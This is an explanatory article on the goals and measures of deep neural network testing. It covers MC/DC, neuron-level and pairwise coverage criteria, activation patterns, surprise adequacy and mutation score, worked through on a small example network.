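# Goals and measures of testing deep neural networks: bug finding, safety, efficiency and internal analysis

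## What is being tested in a neural network, and for what four purposes?

Testing a deep neural network means running the trained network on chosen inputs and checking its outputs. The network may sort photographs, steer a car or write text. Testers may want a list of inputs on which it fails, an estimate of how often it will fail in use, a way to get either with less effort, or knowledge of how its inner parts behave. Some methods track how much of a network the tests have exercised. The earliest work on these methods in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, dates from 2017.

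Testing can show that a network fails on some input, but it can't prove that the network never fails. Verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in some range. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) reports that verification problems are usually so hard to compute that the methods it reviewed struggled with networks of industrial size, whereas testing can handle such networks but doesn't provide the same guarantee.

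### What a network computes

A feedforward network is a chain of layers, each made up of neurons. Each neuron holds one number, its activation, which depends on the network's current input. The first layer's activations are the input itself, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The last layer has one number for each possible answer, and the layers in between are called hidden layers.

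Every neuron after the first layer gets its number from the layer before. The program multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, a fixed number that belongs to the connection between the two neurons, and adds up the products together with a constant called the bias:

u = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each hidden layer then applies an activation function, which turns u into the activation v. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so v = max(0, u). The network's output label is the position of the largest number in the last layer.

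*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and Kroening, 2018) gives an example network with two input neurons, two hidden layers of three neurons each, two output neurons, and biases of zero. The weights into the first hidden layer are (4, 1), (0, −2) and (−1, 1). For the input (0, 1), the three sums are therefore 1, −2 and 1, and the activations after ReLU are 1, 0 and 1. The first neuron of the next layer has weights (2, −7, 1), which gives 2·1 − 7·0 + 1·1 = 3. The other two sums in that layer are −2 and 8, so its activations are 3, 0 and 8. The example does not specify the last set of weights. If the first output neuron adds the first two activations and the second copies the third, the outputs are 3 and 8, and the label is the second class.

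A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them over many labelled examples until the network labels those examples correctly as often as possible. Language models have other kinds of layers as well, and their last layer gives a probability for each possible next piece of text, but they also consist of learned weights and activations that change with the input.

### Where ordinary software testing breaks down

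An ordinary program's behaviour is written in its code. If a programmer has written "if the speed is above 50, brake", a tester can read that line and choose one input for each side of the branch. The program that runs the small network above does the same multiplications and additions for every input, and only the ReLU step has two cases, so a single photograph may well execute every line. Two networks of the same shape, one trained on cats and one on tumours, can share all of that code and differ only in their weights. Sun and colleagues say that networks lack the traditional flow of control, so it is not obvious what branch coverage would mean for them.

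Repairing a neural network also differs from repairing ordinary software. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of dogs and cats and mislabels a cat as a dog. The mistake can't be traced to a line of code, and nobody knows what the individual weights mean. Some pictures will always be misclassified, so a single wrong answer does not show that the network is defective, and a customer may be content with one mistake in 10,000.

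Testers run a network on a set of inputs, called the test suite, and rely on a test oracle, the rule or person that decides whether each output is right. A payroll program's specification supplies its oracle, but no specification lists which arrangements of pixels make a cat. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) explains that without an automated oracle, a human has to judge the behaviour. For machine learning this usually means paying people to label data, which *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) counts among the main practical differences from ordinary testing. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes two ways an oracle can be wrong: a miss, where the tester believes that a faulty program passed, and a false alarm, where the tester believes that a sound program failed.

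Software engineers distinguish failures from their causes, which they call faults. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues list the two as different threats to dependability in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. In a neural network, a failure is a wrong or unacceptable output on one input. If the training photographs included no cats in snow and the network labels a thousand snowy cats as dogs, there are a thousand failures but arguably only one fault. The fault need not be in the code. Zhang and colleagues look for faults in the data, the training program and the underlying software library. "Bug" is an informal word for either a failure or a fault, so a bug count means little unless the reader knows which the tester counted.

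One way around the oracle problem, which has shaped much of the field, is to take a photograph that a person has already labelled and the network classifies correctly, then change every pixel very slightly. The correct label should stay the same, so if the network's label changes, the tester has found a failure without asking anyone to label the new image. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Sun and colleagues measure the change by the largest alteration to any single pixel, written ‖x − x′‖∞, and require it to stay below a bound. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the bound is 0.1, each pixel must change by less than a tenth of the full range. If the bound is too large, the alteration may change what the picture shows, and the reported failure is then false.

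Robustness is how far an input can change, while the right answer stays the same, before the network fails. Under Zhang and colleagues' local definition, a network h is δ-robust at the input x if h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ within distance δ of x. This definition does not require the label to be correct, so a network that labels a cat image and every input within δ of it as a dog is still δ-robust at that image. Testers therefore start from inputs that the network labels correctly.

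### Code coverage and MC/DC

Testers of ordinary programs have long used code coverage to judge whether they have tested enough. Coverage is the share of certain items in the code that the tests have exercised, and coverage criteria differ in which items they count. Statement coverage counts the program's statements, and it is a weak criterion. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) shows a fragment that begins "if (x > 1) and (y = 0) then z := z / x". One test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 runs every statement in the fragment, but it would also have passed if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and".

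Stronger criteria apply to a program's decisions, which are whole true-or-false expressions, and their conditions, which are the smallest true-or-false parts. Decision coverage requires each decision to come out both true and false during testing, and condition coverage requires the same of each condition. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires both, along with tests showing that each condition can change the decision on its own. DO-178B, the guidance that developers followed to get US approval for airborne software, required MC/DC only for level A, the software on which continued safe flight and landing depends. Its successor, DO-178C, kept the requirement.

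Take the decision ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4), which has three conditions. Four tests achieve MC/DC:

| Test | a | b | c | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 | true | false | true | true |

Only c changes between tests 1 and 2, and the decision changes from false to true. Only b changes between tests 2 and 3, and the decision returns to false. Only a changes between tests 3 and 4, and the decision becomes true again. The tests therefore show that each condition can change the decision while the other two stay the same.

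Compare a suite of two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. It achieves condition coverage and decision coverage. Now let the programmer type "and" for the "or". The faulty program still gives true on the first of these tests and false on the second, and passes. Test 2 in the table catches it, because the decision ought to be true there and comes out false. (Sun and colleagues use the same decision and list six tests for it: this pair and the four in the table. The four are enough by themselves.)

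MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for n conditions, whereas testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. With three conditions the difference is small, at four tests versus eight. But Hayhurst and colleagues report real avionics code with more than 36 conditions in one expression. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while testing every combination needs about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second.

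In this scheme, engineers write their tests from the requirements and measure coverage only afterwards, to find code that no requirement led them to test. Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure, not a way of testing, and that tests drawn from the code alone cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot. They argue that aviation relies on coverage because the statistical quality checks that work for physical devices do not work for software. Wiesbrock takes nearly the opposite view of neural networks, holding that their test results can only be interpreted statistically.

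Researchers have still applied the idea to networks. The simplest version is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC by treating a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. These measures are not paired with a list of requirements, as coverage is for aircraft software, so a high figure for a network lacks the same support. Many other measures have followed. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) gathers several of them into one tool, partly because industrial practitioners had told interviewers that the existing ones were hard to use.

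### The four purposes

Sun and colleagues grouped their experiments by four purposes: bug finding, safety statistics, testing efficiency and internal structure analysis. This grouping has proved useful well beyond their criteria, because each purpose involves a different question and a different kind of measure.

| Purpose | The question | The kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| Bug finding | On which inputs does the network fail, and from what causes? | It is a count of failures or of faults, or the share of tests that fail. |
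| Safety statistics | How likely is the network to fail, and how small a change to an input is enough to make it fail? | It is a probability for the first part and a distance for the second. |
| Testing efficiency | What does it cost to find failures or to estimate their frequency? | It is an amount of computing time, of tests or of human labels, often per failure found. |
| Internal structure analysis | How do the layers and neurons behave while the tests run? | It is a separate figure for each layer, neuron or connection. |

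For the second row, Sun and colleagues had in mind the share of adversarial examples among the tests their algorithms generated, the distance of those examples from the original inputs, and coverage. The share describes artificial inputs, so it does not measure how often a network will fail in use. That failure rate is the probability that the network fails on an input drawn from its operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs it will meet there. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, where h(x) is the network's label, c(x) is the true label and D is the operational profile, correctness is Pr[h(x) = c(x)] for x drawn from D, and the failure rate is one minus correctness.

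An example in Wiesbrock shows how much the profile matters. A classifier correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, and on pictures in that proportion the accuracy is 90.7%.

Suppose another pet classifier receives sharp daylight photographs 98% of the time and dark, blurred ones 2% of the time. It fails on 1% of the sharp photographs and 40% of the dark ones, so its overall failure rate is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.0178, or about 1.8%. The testers don't know these figures. One tester collects 1,000 dark photographs, has people label them, and finds about 400 failures, or one for every two or three labels. A colleague who draws 1,000 photographs at random from the operational profile finds about 18, or one for every 56 labels.

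The dark suite is far better for finding bugs and costs less per failure, though most of its 400 failures may come from a single fault. Its 40% failure rate is more than twenty times too high as an estimate of the network's overall rate. Knowing that dark photographs make up 2% of the profile doesn't help much, because the suite contains no daylight photographs. Based on this suite alone, the true rate could be anything from 0.8%, if the network never fails in daylight, to 98.8%, if it always does. The random suite puts the rate near 1.8%, but it includes only about 20 dark photographs, too few to show what goes wrong in the dark. Neither suite would help much in learning what a particular neuron responds to. Pairs of photographs that differ in one detail would be more useful for that.

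## How is coverage defined inside a neural network?

Code coverage counts items such as statements or decisions. In a neural network, researchers have counted single neurons, ranges of one neuron's activation, pairs of neurons, and the on-off pattern of all the neurons. These criteria are structural because the items come from the network itself, not from the task it performs.

The small network from the previous section is enough to show how each criterion works. Call the neurons of its first hidden layer p₁, p₂ and p₃, and those of its second hidden layer q₁, q₂ and q₃. With inputs x₁ and x₂, the sums before ReLU are:

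p₁ = 4x₁ + x₂, p₂ = −2x₂, p₃ = −x₁ + x₂

q₁ = 2p₁ − 7p₂ + p₃, q₂ = 3p₁ + 6p₂ − 5p₃, q₃ = −p₁ + 4p₂ + 9p₃

The second line uses the values of p₁, p₂ and p₃ after ReLU, so any negative value becomes zero first. Sun and colleagues run the network on the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1), which give these sums:

| Input | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
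| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 | 12 | 8 |
| Sign change | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |

A neuron counts as active here if ReLU leaves its sum unchanged, which includes a sum of exactly zero. It changes sign between two tests if it is active on only one of them. So p₂ is active on both inputs, and only p₁, q₁ and q₃ change sign.

### Single neurons

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage. For most of the networks they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, so code coverage was useless as a guide. Write N for the set of neurons, T for the test suite and φ(n, x) for the activation of neuron n on input x. Then, with vertical bars for the number of items in a set:

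neuron coverage = |{n in N : φ(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

The tester chooses the threshold t, which is often zero. In an example from Pei and colleagues, a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, giving a coverage of 62.5%. In the toy network, the two tests activate every hidden neuron except p₃, so neuron coverage is 5/6, or 83%.

Small changes to the definition can greatly change the coverage score. The input (0, 0) makes all six sums in the toy network exactly zero. That one test covers every neuron under the rule of Sun and colleagues, but none under the rule of Pei and colleagues with t = 0. Real networks have biases and rarely produce exact zeros, but their coverage also depends on the threshold. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports the coverage that standard test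 sets achieved on several networks. For LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST image collection, neuron coverage was 100% with a threshold of 0 and 24% with a threshold of 0.75. For ResNet20, which sorts small colour photographs, the same change in threshold reduced coverage from 100% to 14%.

Pei and colleagues motivate neuron coverage with the example of a clown's red nose. A network that tells faces from cars might make a mistake on it, because the neuron that responds to noses and the one that responds to redness are rarely active together. But an ordinary face and a red car would be enough for neuron coverage to count both neurons as covered, because it doesn't record which neurons are active together. It also doesn't record how far a neuron's activation exceeds the threshold.

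Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, addressed the strength of activation. They run the training data through the network and note the lowest and highest output of each neuron n, lowₙ and highₙ. They then cut the range between the two into k equal sections and count how many the tests reach:

multisection coverage = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

Suppose q₁ ranged from 0 to 3 on the training data and k is 3. After ReLU, the two toy tests give q₁ the values 0.8 and 0. Both fall in the lowest section, so the coverage of q₁ is one third.

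Each test gives a neuron only one value, so it can reach only one of that neuron's sections. The size of the suite therefore limits the score. Ma and colleagues ran the 10,000 MNIST test images through LeNet-4, a slightly larger digit reader, and reached 70.4% of the sections with k = 1,000 but only 39.7% with k = 10,000. The lower score is less poor than it looks, because 10,000 values spread uniformly at random over 10,000 sections would reach only about 63% of them. For VGG-19, a network that classifies photographs, they used 5,000 images and 10,000 sections, so the highest possible score was 50%, and the images reached 13.5%.

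Boundary coverage concerns values outside the training range. If U is the number of neurons that some test pushes above highₙ, and L the number that some test pushes below lowₙ, then:

boundary coverage = (U + L) / (2 × |N|)

Ma and colleagues also define strong neuron activation coverage, U / |N|, which leaves out the lower side. Measuring the upper side separately is useful because ReLU never outputs a negative number, so if a neuron output zero for even one training image, no test can push its output lower. If that holds for every neuron, boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%.

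A test set that resembles the training data will score low on both measures, however large it is. The exact score seems to depend on details that papers rarely state. On the MNIST test images, Ma and colleagues measured a boundary coverage of 43.3% for LeNet-1, while Usman and colleagues measured 0.87% for a network of the same name. The weights or the measuring code may have differed, and either difference would make it hard to compare coverage figures between papers.

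### Neurons within a layer

Top-k coverage depends on a neuron's rank within its layer. For each test and each layer, the tester picks out the k neurons with the largest outputs:

top-k coverage = (neurons that are in their layer's top k on at least one test) / |N|

With k = 1, the toy network's neurons with the highest output in their layers are p₁ and q₂ on input (0.1, 0), and p₂ and q₂ on (0, −1). These are three of the six hidden neurons, so top-k coverage is 50%. Adding the same constant to every neuron's output in a layer would change neuron coverage but not top-k coverage, since the ranking would stay the same.

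Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, the distinct combinations of leading neurons across all layers. The toy tests produce two, (p₁, q₂) and (p₂, q₂). This measure does record combinations, but in a large network nearly every input may produce a new one, in which case the pattern count adds little information beyond the number of inputs. In ResNet-50, which has 176 layers by their count, 5,000 photographs gave 4,999 top-1 patterns.

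### Pairs of neurons in adjacent layers

Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to record whether one neuron affects another, which none of these measures does. Each item to cover is a pair of neurons, a condition in one layer and a decision in the next, and each pair takes two tests.

A condition in a program is either true or false, so it can change in only one way. A neuron can change sign, or it can keep its sign and change its value a lot. The tester supplies a value function g that decides what counts as a lot, for instance a doubling. Combining the two kinds of change gives four criteria, named for the condition first and the decision second:

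| Criterion | Condition neuron | Other neurons in the condition's layer | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | changes sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| Value-sign (VS) | keeps its sign, changes value | keep their signs | changes sign |
| Sign-value (SV) | changes sign | keep their signs | keeps its sign, changes value |
| Value-value (VV) | keeps its sign, changes value | keep their signs | keeps its sign, changes value |

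If O is the set of pairs and f is any of the four rules, the formula is:

coverage by f = |{pairs in O : some two tests in T satisfy f for that pair}| / |O|

The toy network has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs between its hidden layers. Between (0.1, 0) and (0, −1), only p₁ changes sign in the first hidden layer, and q₁ and q₃ change sign in the next. The two tests therefore cover the pairs (p₁, q₁) and (p₁, q₃), so sign-sign coverage is 2/9, or 22%, compared with 83% for neuron coverage. This result depends on counting a sum of exactly zero as active. If zero counted as inactive, p₂ would change sign along with p₁ and the tests would cover no pairs, although neuron coverage would still be 5/6.

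An example from Sun and colleagues casts doubt on their claim that covering a pair in this way is evidence that the condition's change of sign affects the decision independently. In it, the sum q₁ fell from 0.8 to −14. The change in p₁ from 0.4 to 0 lowered it by 0.8, and the change in p₂ from 0 to 2 lowered it by 14. If only p₁ had changed, q₁ would have been exactly zero, which still counts as active. So p₂ caused the change of sign, but this method attributes the change to p₁ because p₂ kept its own sign. Software MC/DC holds the other conditions fixed, whereas here they only have to keep their signs, so their values can still change a lot.

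The other three criteria cover effects that sign-sign coverage misses. Between the inputs (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1), no neuron in the first hidden layer changes sign, but q₃ drops from 8 to −0.5. If the fall in p₁ from 1 to 0.5 satisfies g, the two inputs cover (p₁, q₃) under value-sign coverage. Between (0, −1) and (0.1, −0.1), p₁ is the only neuron in its layer that changes sign, and q₂ stays positive but falls from 12 to 2.1, a factor of 5.7. If that fall satisfies g, the two inputs cover (p₁, q₂) under sign-value coverage. An example for value-value coverage is the pair (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5), between which the signs in the first hidden layer stay the same and q₃ falls from 8 to 2.7.

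Sun and colleagues let a set of neurons, which they call a feature, take the place of a single neuron. A feature changes sign only if every neuron in it does. Grouping neurons this way keeps the number of pairs manageable in large networks, where the number of single-neuron pairs between two layers is the product of their sizes. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) argues that the approach assumes a feedforward, fully connected network and cannot be applied to designs such as recurrent networks. The objection is too broad about full connectivity, because Sun and colleagues did apply the approach to convolutional networks, in which each neuron receives input from only part of the previous layer.

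On real test sets, pairs are much harder to cover than neurons. Using whole groups of neurons as features, Usman and colleagues measured a sign-sign coverage of 5.8% for LeNet-1 on test images that gave it 100% neuron coverage. But coverage varied widely across the four criteria. On the same network and images, value-sign coverage was 23%, sign-value coverage 63% and value-value coverage 100%.

### Whole activation patterns

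Safety coverage goes furthest. An activation pattern is the full list of which hidden neurons are active and which are not, and every input has exactly one. In the version that Sun and colleagues define:

safety coverage = (activation patterns that T produces) / (activation patterns that some input can produce)

Six neurons could form 2⁶ = 64 patterns, but the toy network's equations allow only 13. Twelve of these occur in wedges of the plane that meet at the origin, and the last, with all six neurons active, occurs only at (0, 0). (Sun and colleagues call the regions hyper-rectangles, though these are not rectangular.) The two tests (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) produce different patterns, so their safety coverage is 2/13, or about 15%.

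One test per region is not enough, because the predicted class can change within a region even though the network computes a single linear formula there. In the output layer from the previous section, the first output adds q₁ and q₂ after ReLU and the second copies q₃. The input (0.1, 0.5) gives outputs of 2.9 and 2.7, so the network predicts the first class. The input (0.1, 0.6) has the same activation pattern, but its outputs are 3.0 and 3.5, so the network predicts the second class. A test suite could therefore cover all 13 patterns without testing both sides of the border between the classes in this region.

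Sun and colleagues trace safety coverage to *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017). There, the items to cover are variants of one image in which each pixel differs from the original by a whole number of steps of size τ. A network's confidence can change only so fast as the image changes. If τ is small enough relative to that limit, and no variant within a chosen distance is an adversarial example, then no other image within that distance is one either. Checking all the variants can therefore provide a proof, which covering activation patterns can't. But it takes an enormous amount of computation. Wicker and colleagues estimate that the search has about 50,000¹⁰⁰ states for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

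Activation patterns also soon become too numerous to cover. One of the digit networks in the experiments of Sun and colleagues has five hidden layers with 76, 55, 74, 98 and 75 neurons. It has 378 hidden neurons and 22,852 pairs of neurons in adjacent hidden layers, but 2³⁷⁸ conceivable patterns, a number with 114 digits. Many of those patterns can't occur, as in the toy network. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that the average number of patterns in a network with random starting weights is at most the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. In their experiments, the bound remained a good guide during training. For six neurons and two inputs, the bound is 36. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and 378⁷⁸⁴ is far larger than 2³⁷⁸, so the bound doesn't reduce the number of conceivable patterns for the digit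 network.

The denominator of the formula, the total number of regions, is impractical to compute for most networks. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) examined several definitions of the regions on which a network is linear and proved that counting them is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general method. A tester may therefore know that a test suite produced 5,000 patterns but not what share of the total that is.

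### Stronger and weaker criteria

To compare criteria, Sun and colleagues use a relation that software testers call subsumption. Write M_A(T) for the coverage of suite T under criterion A. Then A is weaker than B if, for every suite T:

M_A(T) < 1 implies M_B(T) < 1

In other words, no suite can complete B while leaving A incomplete. By this definition decision coverage is weaker than MC/DC.

Neuron coverage is weaker than sign-sign coverage. In a network with at least two hidden layers, a test suite that covers every pair between those layers also achieves full neuron coverage. Each hidden neuron belongs to some pair, as either its condition or its decision. The neuron changes sign between the two tests that cover this pair, so it is active on one of them.

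Full neuron coverage does not imply full sign-sign coverage. In the toy network, (0, −1) activates p₂, q₂ and q₃, and (0, 1) activates p₁, p₃, q₁ and q₃. Together, the two tests achieve full neuron coverage, but sign-sign coverage is zero because p₁, p₂ and p₃ all change sign from one test to the other, so none changes alone.

Sun and colleagues prove these relations:

| Criterion | Weaker than |
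|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Sign-sign, value-sign and multisection coverage |
| Multisection coverage | Sign-value and value-value coverage |
| Boundary coverage (upper side only) | Sign-value and value-value coverage |
| Top-k coverage | Value-sign and value-value coverage |
| Sign-sign coverage | Safety coverage |

The three middle rows hold only for a suitable value function g. For example, boundary coverage ranks below sign-value coverage only if g requires the decision neuron to exceed its training maximum. In their digit experiments, Sun and colleagues used a different g for sign-value coverage. It required the decision neuron's value to at least double, which can happen without the value coming near its maximum. For multisection coverage, g has to specify a particular section, so a tester would need a separate value function for each section. The LeNet-1 results show how much the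 choice of g matters. Value-value coverage was 100% while boundary coverage was below 1%, although value-value coverage is supposedly the stronger criterion.

The relation in the last row is simpler to justify. Whether two tests cover a pair under the sign-sign rule depends only on their activation patterns, so a suite that produces every possible pattern covers every pair that any two inputs could cover. If no two inputs can cover some pair, no suite can reach 100% sign-sign coverage, and the relation fails. In the toy network, eight tests cover all nine pairs: (2, 1), (0.1, 0.5), (−1, 1), (−20, −1), (−2, −1), (0, −1), (0.1, 0) and (0.1, −0.1). They produce only 8 of the 13 patterns, so their safety coverage is incomplete.

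Sun and colleagues justify their criteria by their place in this order. They argue that neuron coverage is too easy, because a few ordinary inputs can complete it, and that safety coverage is computationally intractable. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100%. But the inputs have to be varied. In *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021), one picture of a piece of clothing gave 36% neuron coverage, and a search that added 92 altered pictures raised it only to 57%.

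On the small digit networks, which had three to five hidden layers of at most 99 neurons each, a program that searched for suitable pairs of inputs achieved between 87% and 100% sign-sign coverage. On the much larger clothing network, Berthier and colleagues ran a similar search for ten rounds and reached 0.003%. So the middle ground that Sun and colleagues describe exists for small networks, but larger ones require features or some other shortcut.

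A stronger criterion in this order needs at least as many tests as a weaker one, but *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) points out that no theory guarantees that it detects more faults, even for ordinary software. This matters for a suggestion, passed on by Huang and colleagues, that carmakers could match coverage criteria for networks to the safety levels of automotive software, as aviation does with MC/DC. Such matching would make sense if completing a stronger criterion exposed more failures.

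The toy network provides a counterexample. Suppose it gives wrong answers on every input with the same activation pattern as (0, 1) and right answers everywhere else. The two tests (0, −1) and (0, 1), which complete neuron coverage but cover no pairs, expose the fault. The eight tests that complete sign-sign coverage miss it because they all have other patterns. If the fault were in a different wedge, the eight tests could just as easily expose it and the two tests miss it.

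*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* expects that most pairs of network criteria can't be ranked because neither is weaker than the other, as with branch and condition coverage in software. It suggests instead trying the criteria on many kinds of fault, ideally including real ones that developers met while training their networks.

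## When is a testing measure a coverage criterion?

A test criterion is any rule for judging whether a test suite is adequate or for choosing which tests to run. One example is "Have people label the 500 photographs on which the network is least confident." A coverage criterion is a test criterion that lists requirements for the tests to meet and scores a suite by the share of them it meets. The rule about photographs is not a coverage criterion because it lists no such requirements.

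*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* takes its definition of a coverage criterion from a textbook on ordinary software testing by Ammann and Offutt, who require a criterion's rules to describe the test requirements completely and unambiguously. Some measures with "coverage" in their names do not fit this definition, and at least one measure without the word does.

### From covering method to score

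Sun and colleagues build their four criteria in steps. They start with a covering method f, which specifies when two tests cover a pair of neurons. Applying f to the set O of all pairs gives a set of test conditions, one for each pair. Ideally, a program then finds a suite T that meets them all:

for every pair α in O, there are tests x₁ and x₂ in T such that f(α, x₁, x₂) is true

In practice, T usually leaves some conditions unmet, so the last step is the test criterion M_f, the share of all the conditions that T meets. For the sign-sign rule in the toy network, M_f is the 2/9 from the previous section.

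Sun and colleagues use "criterion" and "metric" interchangeably, and they formally define a test criterion as a percentage. In the abstract of another version of the paper, Sun, Huang and colleagues call the same four measures "test coverage criteria". This loose wording is harmless there because all four measures are based on a list of pairs. But a metric can be any number computed from a test suite, and many such numbers are not based on a list.

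A measure that counts covered items on a fixed list has three useful properties, provided that an item counts as covered once some test, or some pair of tests, meets its condition. Adding tests can't lower the score, because the earlier tests still cover the same items. This property is called monotonicity, and it means that if suite X is part of suite Y, then M(X) ≤ M(Y). The order of the tests doesn't affect the score, and the score can't exceed 100%.

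*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* treats all three properties as essential. If a score can fall when tests are added, a tester can raise it by deleting tests, and a team that writes extra tests after retraining a network may appear to have tested it less. If the score depends on order, two teams can run the same tests and report different coverage. Without an upper bound, nobody can tell how much testing remains or when to stop. Full coverage is often impractical even for ordinary software, because no test can meet some of the requirements, but a team that accepts 80% coverage still needs to know the total.

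### Surprise, input features, diversity and altered networks

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compare a new input with the training data. They record the input's activation trace, the list of activations it produces in a chosen set of neurons, and measure how unusual the trace is. They call the result surprise adequacy. One version, for classifiers, is a ratio of two distances:

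surprise of x = a / b

Here a is the distance from the trace of x to the nearest training trace in the class that the network predicts for x, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class. Suppose the network labels a photograph as a cat, the nearest cat trace is 3 units away, and the nearest trace of another class is 6 units from that cat trace. The surprise is 3/6 = 0.5. If the network also labels a second photograph as a cat, and its nearest cat trace is the same one but 9 units away, its surprise is 9/6 = 1.5.

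The other version estimates how densely the training traces lie around the trace of x, and takes the negative logarithm:

surprise of x = −log(density at x)

Each value describes a single input. A tester can use it to choose tests, so it is a test criterion, but it isn't coverage because it doesn't provide a list of items for the tests to reach. For surprise coverage, the tester creates that list by setting an upper limit U and dividing the range from 0 to U into n equal sections. Coverage is the share of sections that the tests reach. With U = 2 and n = 4, the two cat photographs reach the first and third sections, so coverage is 50%. If the tester raises U to 4 but keeps the section width the same, the photographs reach two of eight sections, or 25%.

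Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the upper limit on surprise, U, is a matter of choice. An input can in theory be arbitrarily surprising, and a very surprising one may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign given to a classifier of animal photographs. Each test reaches only one section of the range, whereas one run of a program can execute many statements. But surprise coverage still qualifies as a coverage criterion once U and the number of sections, n, are fixed, because it has a maximum, never falls as tests are added and doesn't depend on their order.

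Input distribution coverage measures the test inputs rather than the tested network's neurons. As *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* describes it, a second network, called a variational autoencoder, compresses each input into a short list of numbers, its latent features. The items to cover are combinations of these features' values. Suppose there are three features, and the tester divides each one's range into four sections and asks for every combination of sections for each pair of features. Each of the three pairs has 16 combinations, which makes 48 items. One test covers three items, one per pair, so full coverage takes at least 16 tests. This too is a coverage criterion, though not a structural one, and the score would be the same for any network that receives these inputs. The score depends on how well the autoencoder has captured the features that matter.

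Diversity is how much the tests in a suite differ from one another. Testers can compare images by their pixels, their latent features or the activations they cause, and the three methods may disagree. An adversarial example is close to its original in pixels but can be far from it in activations. A diversity score has no list of requirements for the tests to meet, and some versions fall when tests are added. If two tests lie 10 units apart, their average distance is 10. Adding a third test halfway between them adds two distances of 5 and lowers the average to 6.7, even though both original tests are still in the suite.

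Mutation score does have a list. A program makes many altered copies of the network, called mutants, often by imitating mistakes that developers make when they train one. A suite "kills" a mutant if its results tell the mutant apart from the original:

mutation score = (mutants that the suite kills) / (all mutants)

Each mutant is a requirement, so mutation score has the form of a coverage criterion, even though its items are faults rather than parts of the network. If a single test is enough to kill a mutant when its output differs from the original network's, adding tests can't lower the score. But if the tester compares the two networks' average accuracy, adding a thousand easy tests that both get right could shrink the difference until the mutant no longer counts as killed.

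### Neural Coverage

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argued that earlier researchers had chosen the wrong unit. A statement in a program either runs or doesn't, but a neuron below the threshold can still affect the answer, and the neurons in a layer work together. Yuan and colleagues therefore treat the whole layer as the unit. They set out eight requirements for a criterion and designed Neural Coverage (NLC) to satisfy them:

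| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Describe neuron outputs as continuous numbers | A threshold ignores all differences above it and below it. |
| Take account of correlations between neurons | Neurons in a layer process an input jointly. |
| Analyse how a layer's outputs are distributed | Two networks can have the same range of outputs and behave differently. |
| Respond to the density of the outputs | Outputs in sparse regions are more likely to expose failures. |
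| Allow the use of training data | Training data shape how the network works. |
| Use matrix operations | Rewriting older criteria this way made them over 100 times faster. |
| Update cheaply after each new test | Test generators produce inputs a few at a time. |
| Need no settings | Scores under older criteria depend heavily on settings that users have little help in choosing. |

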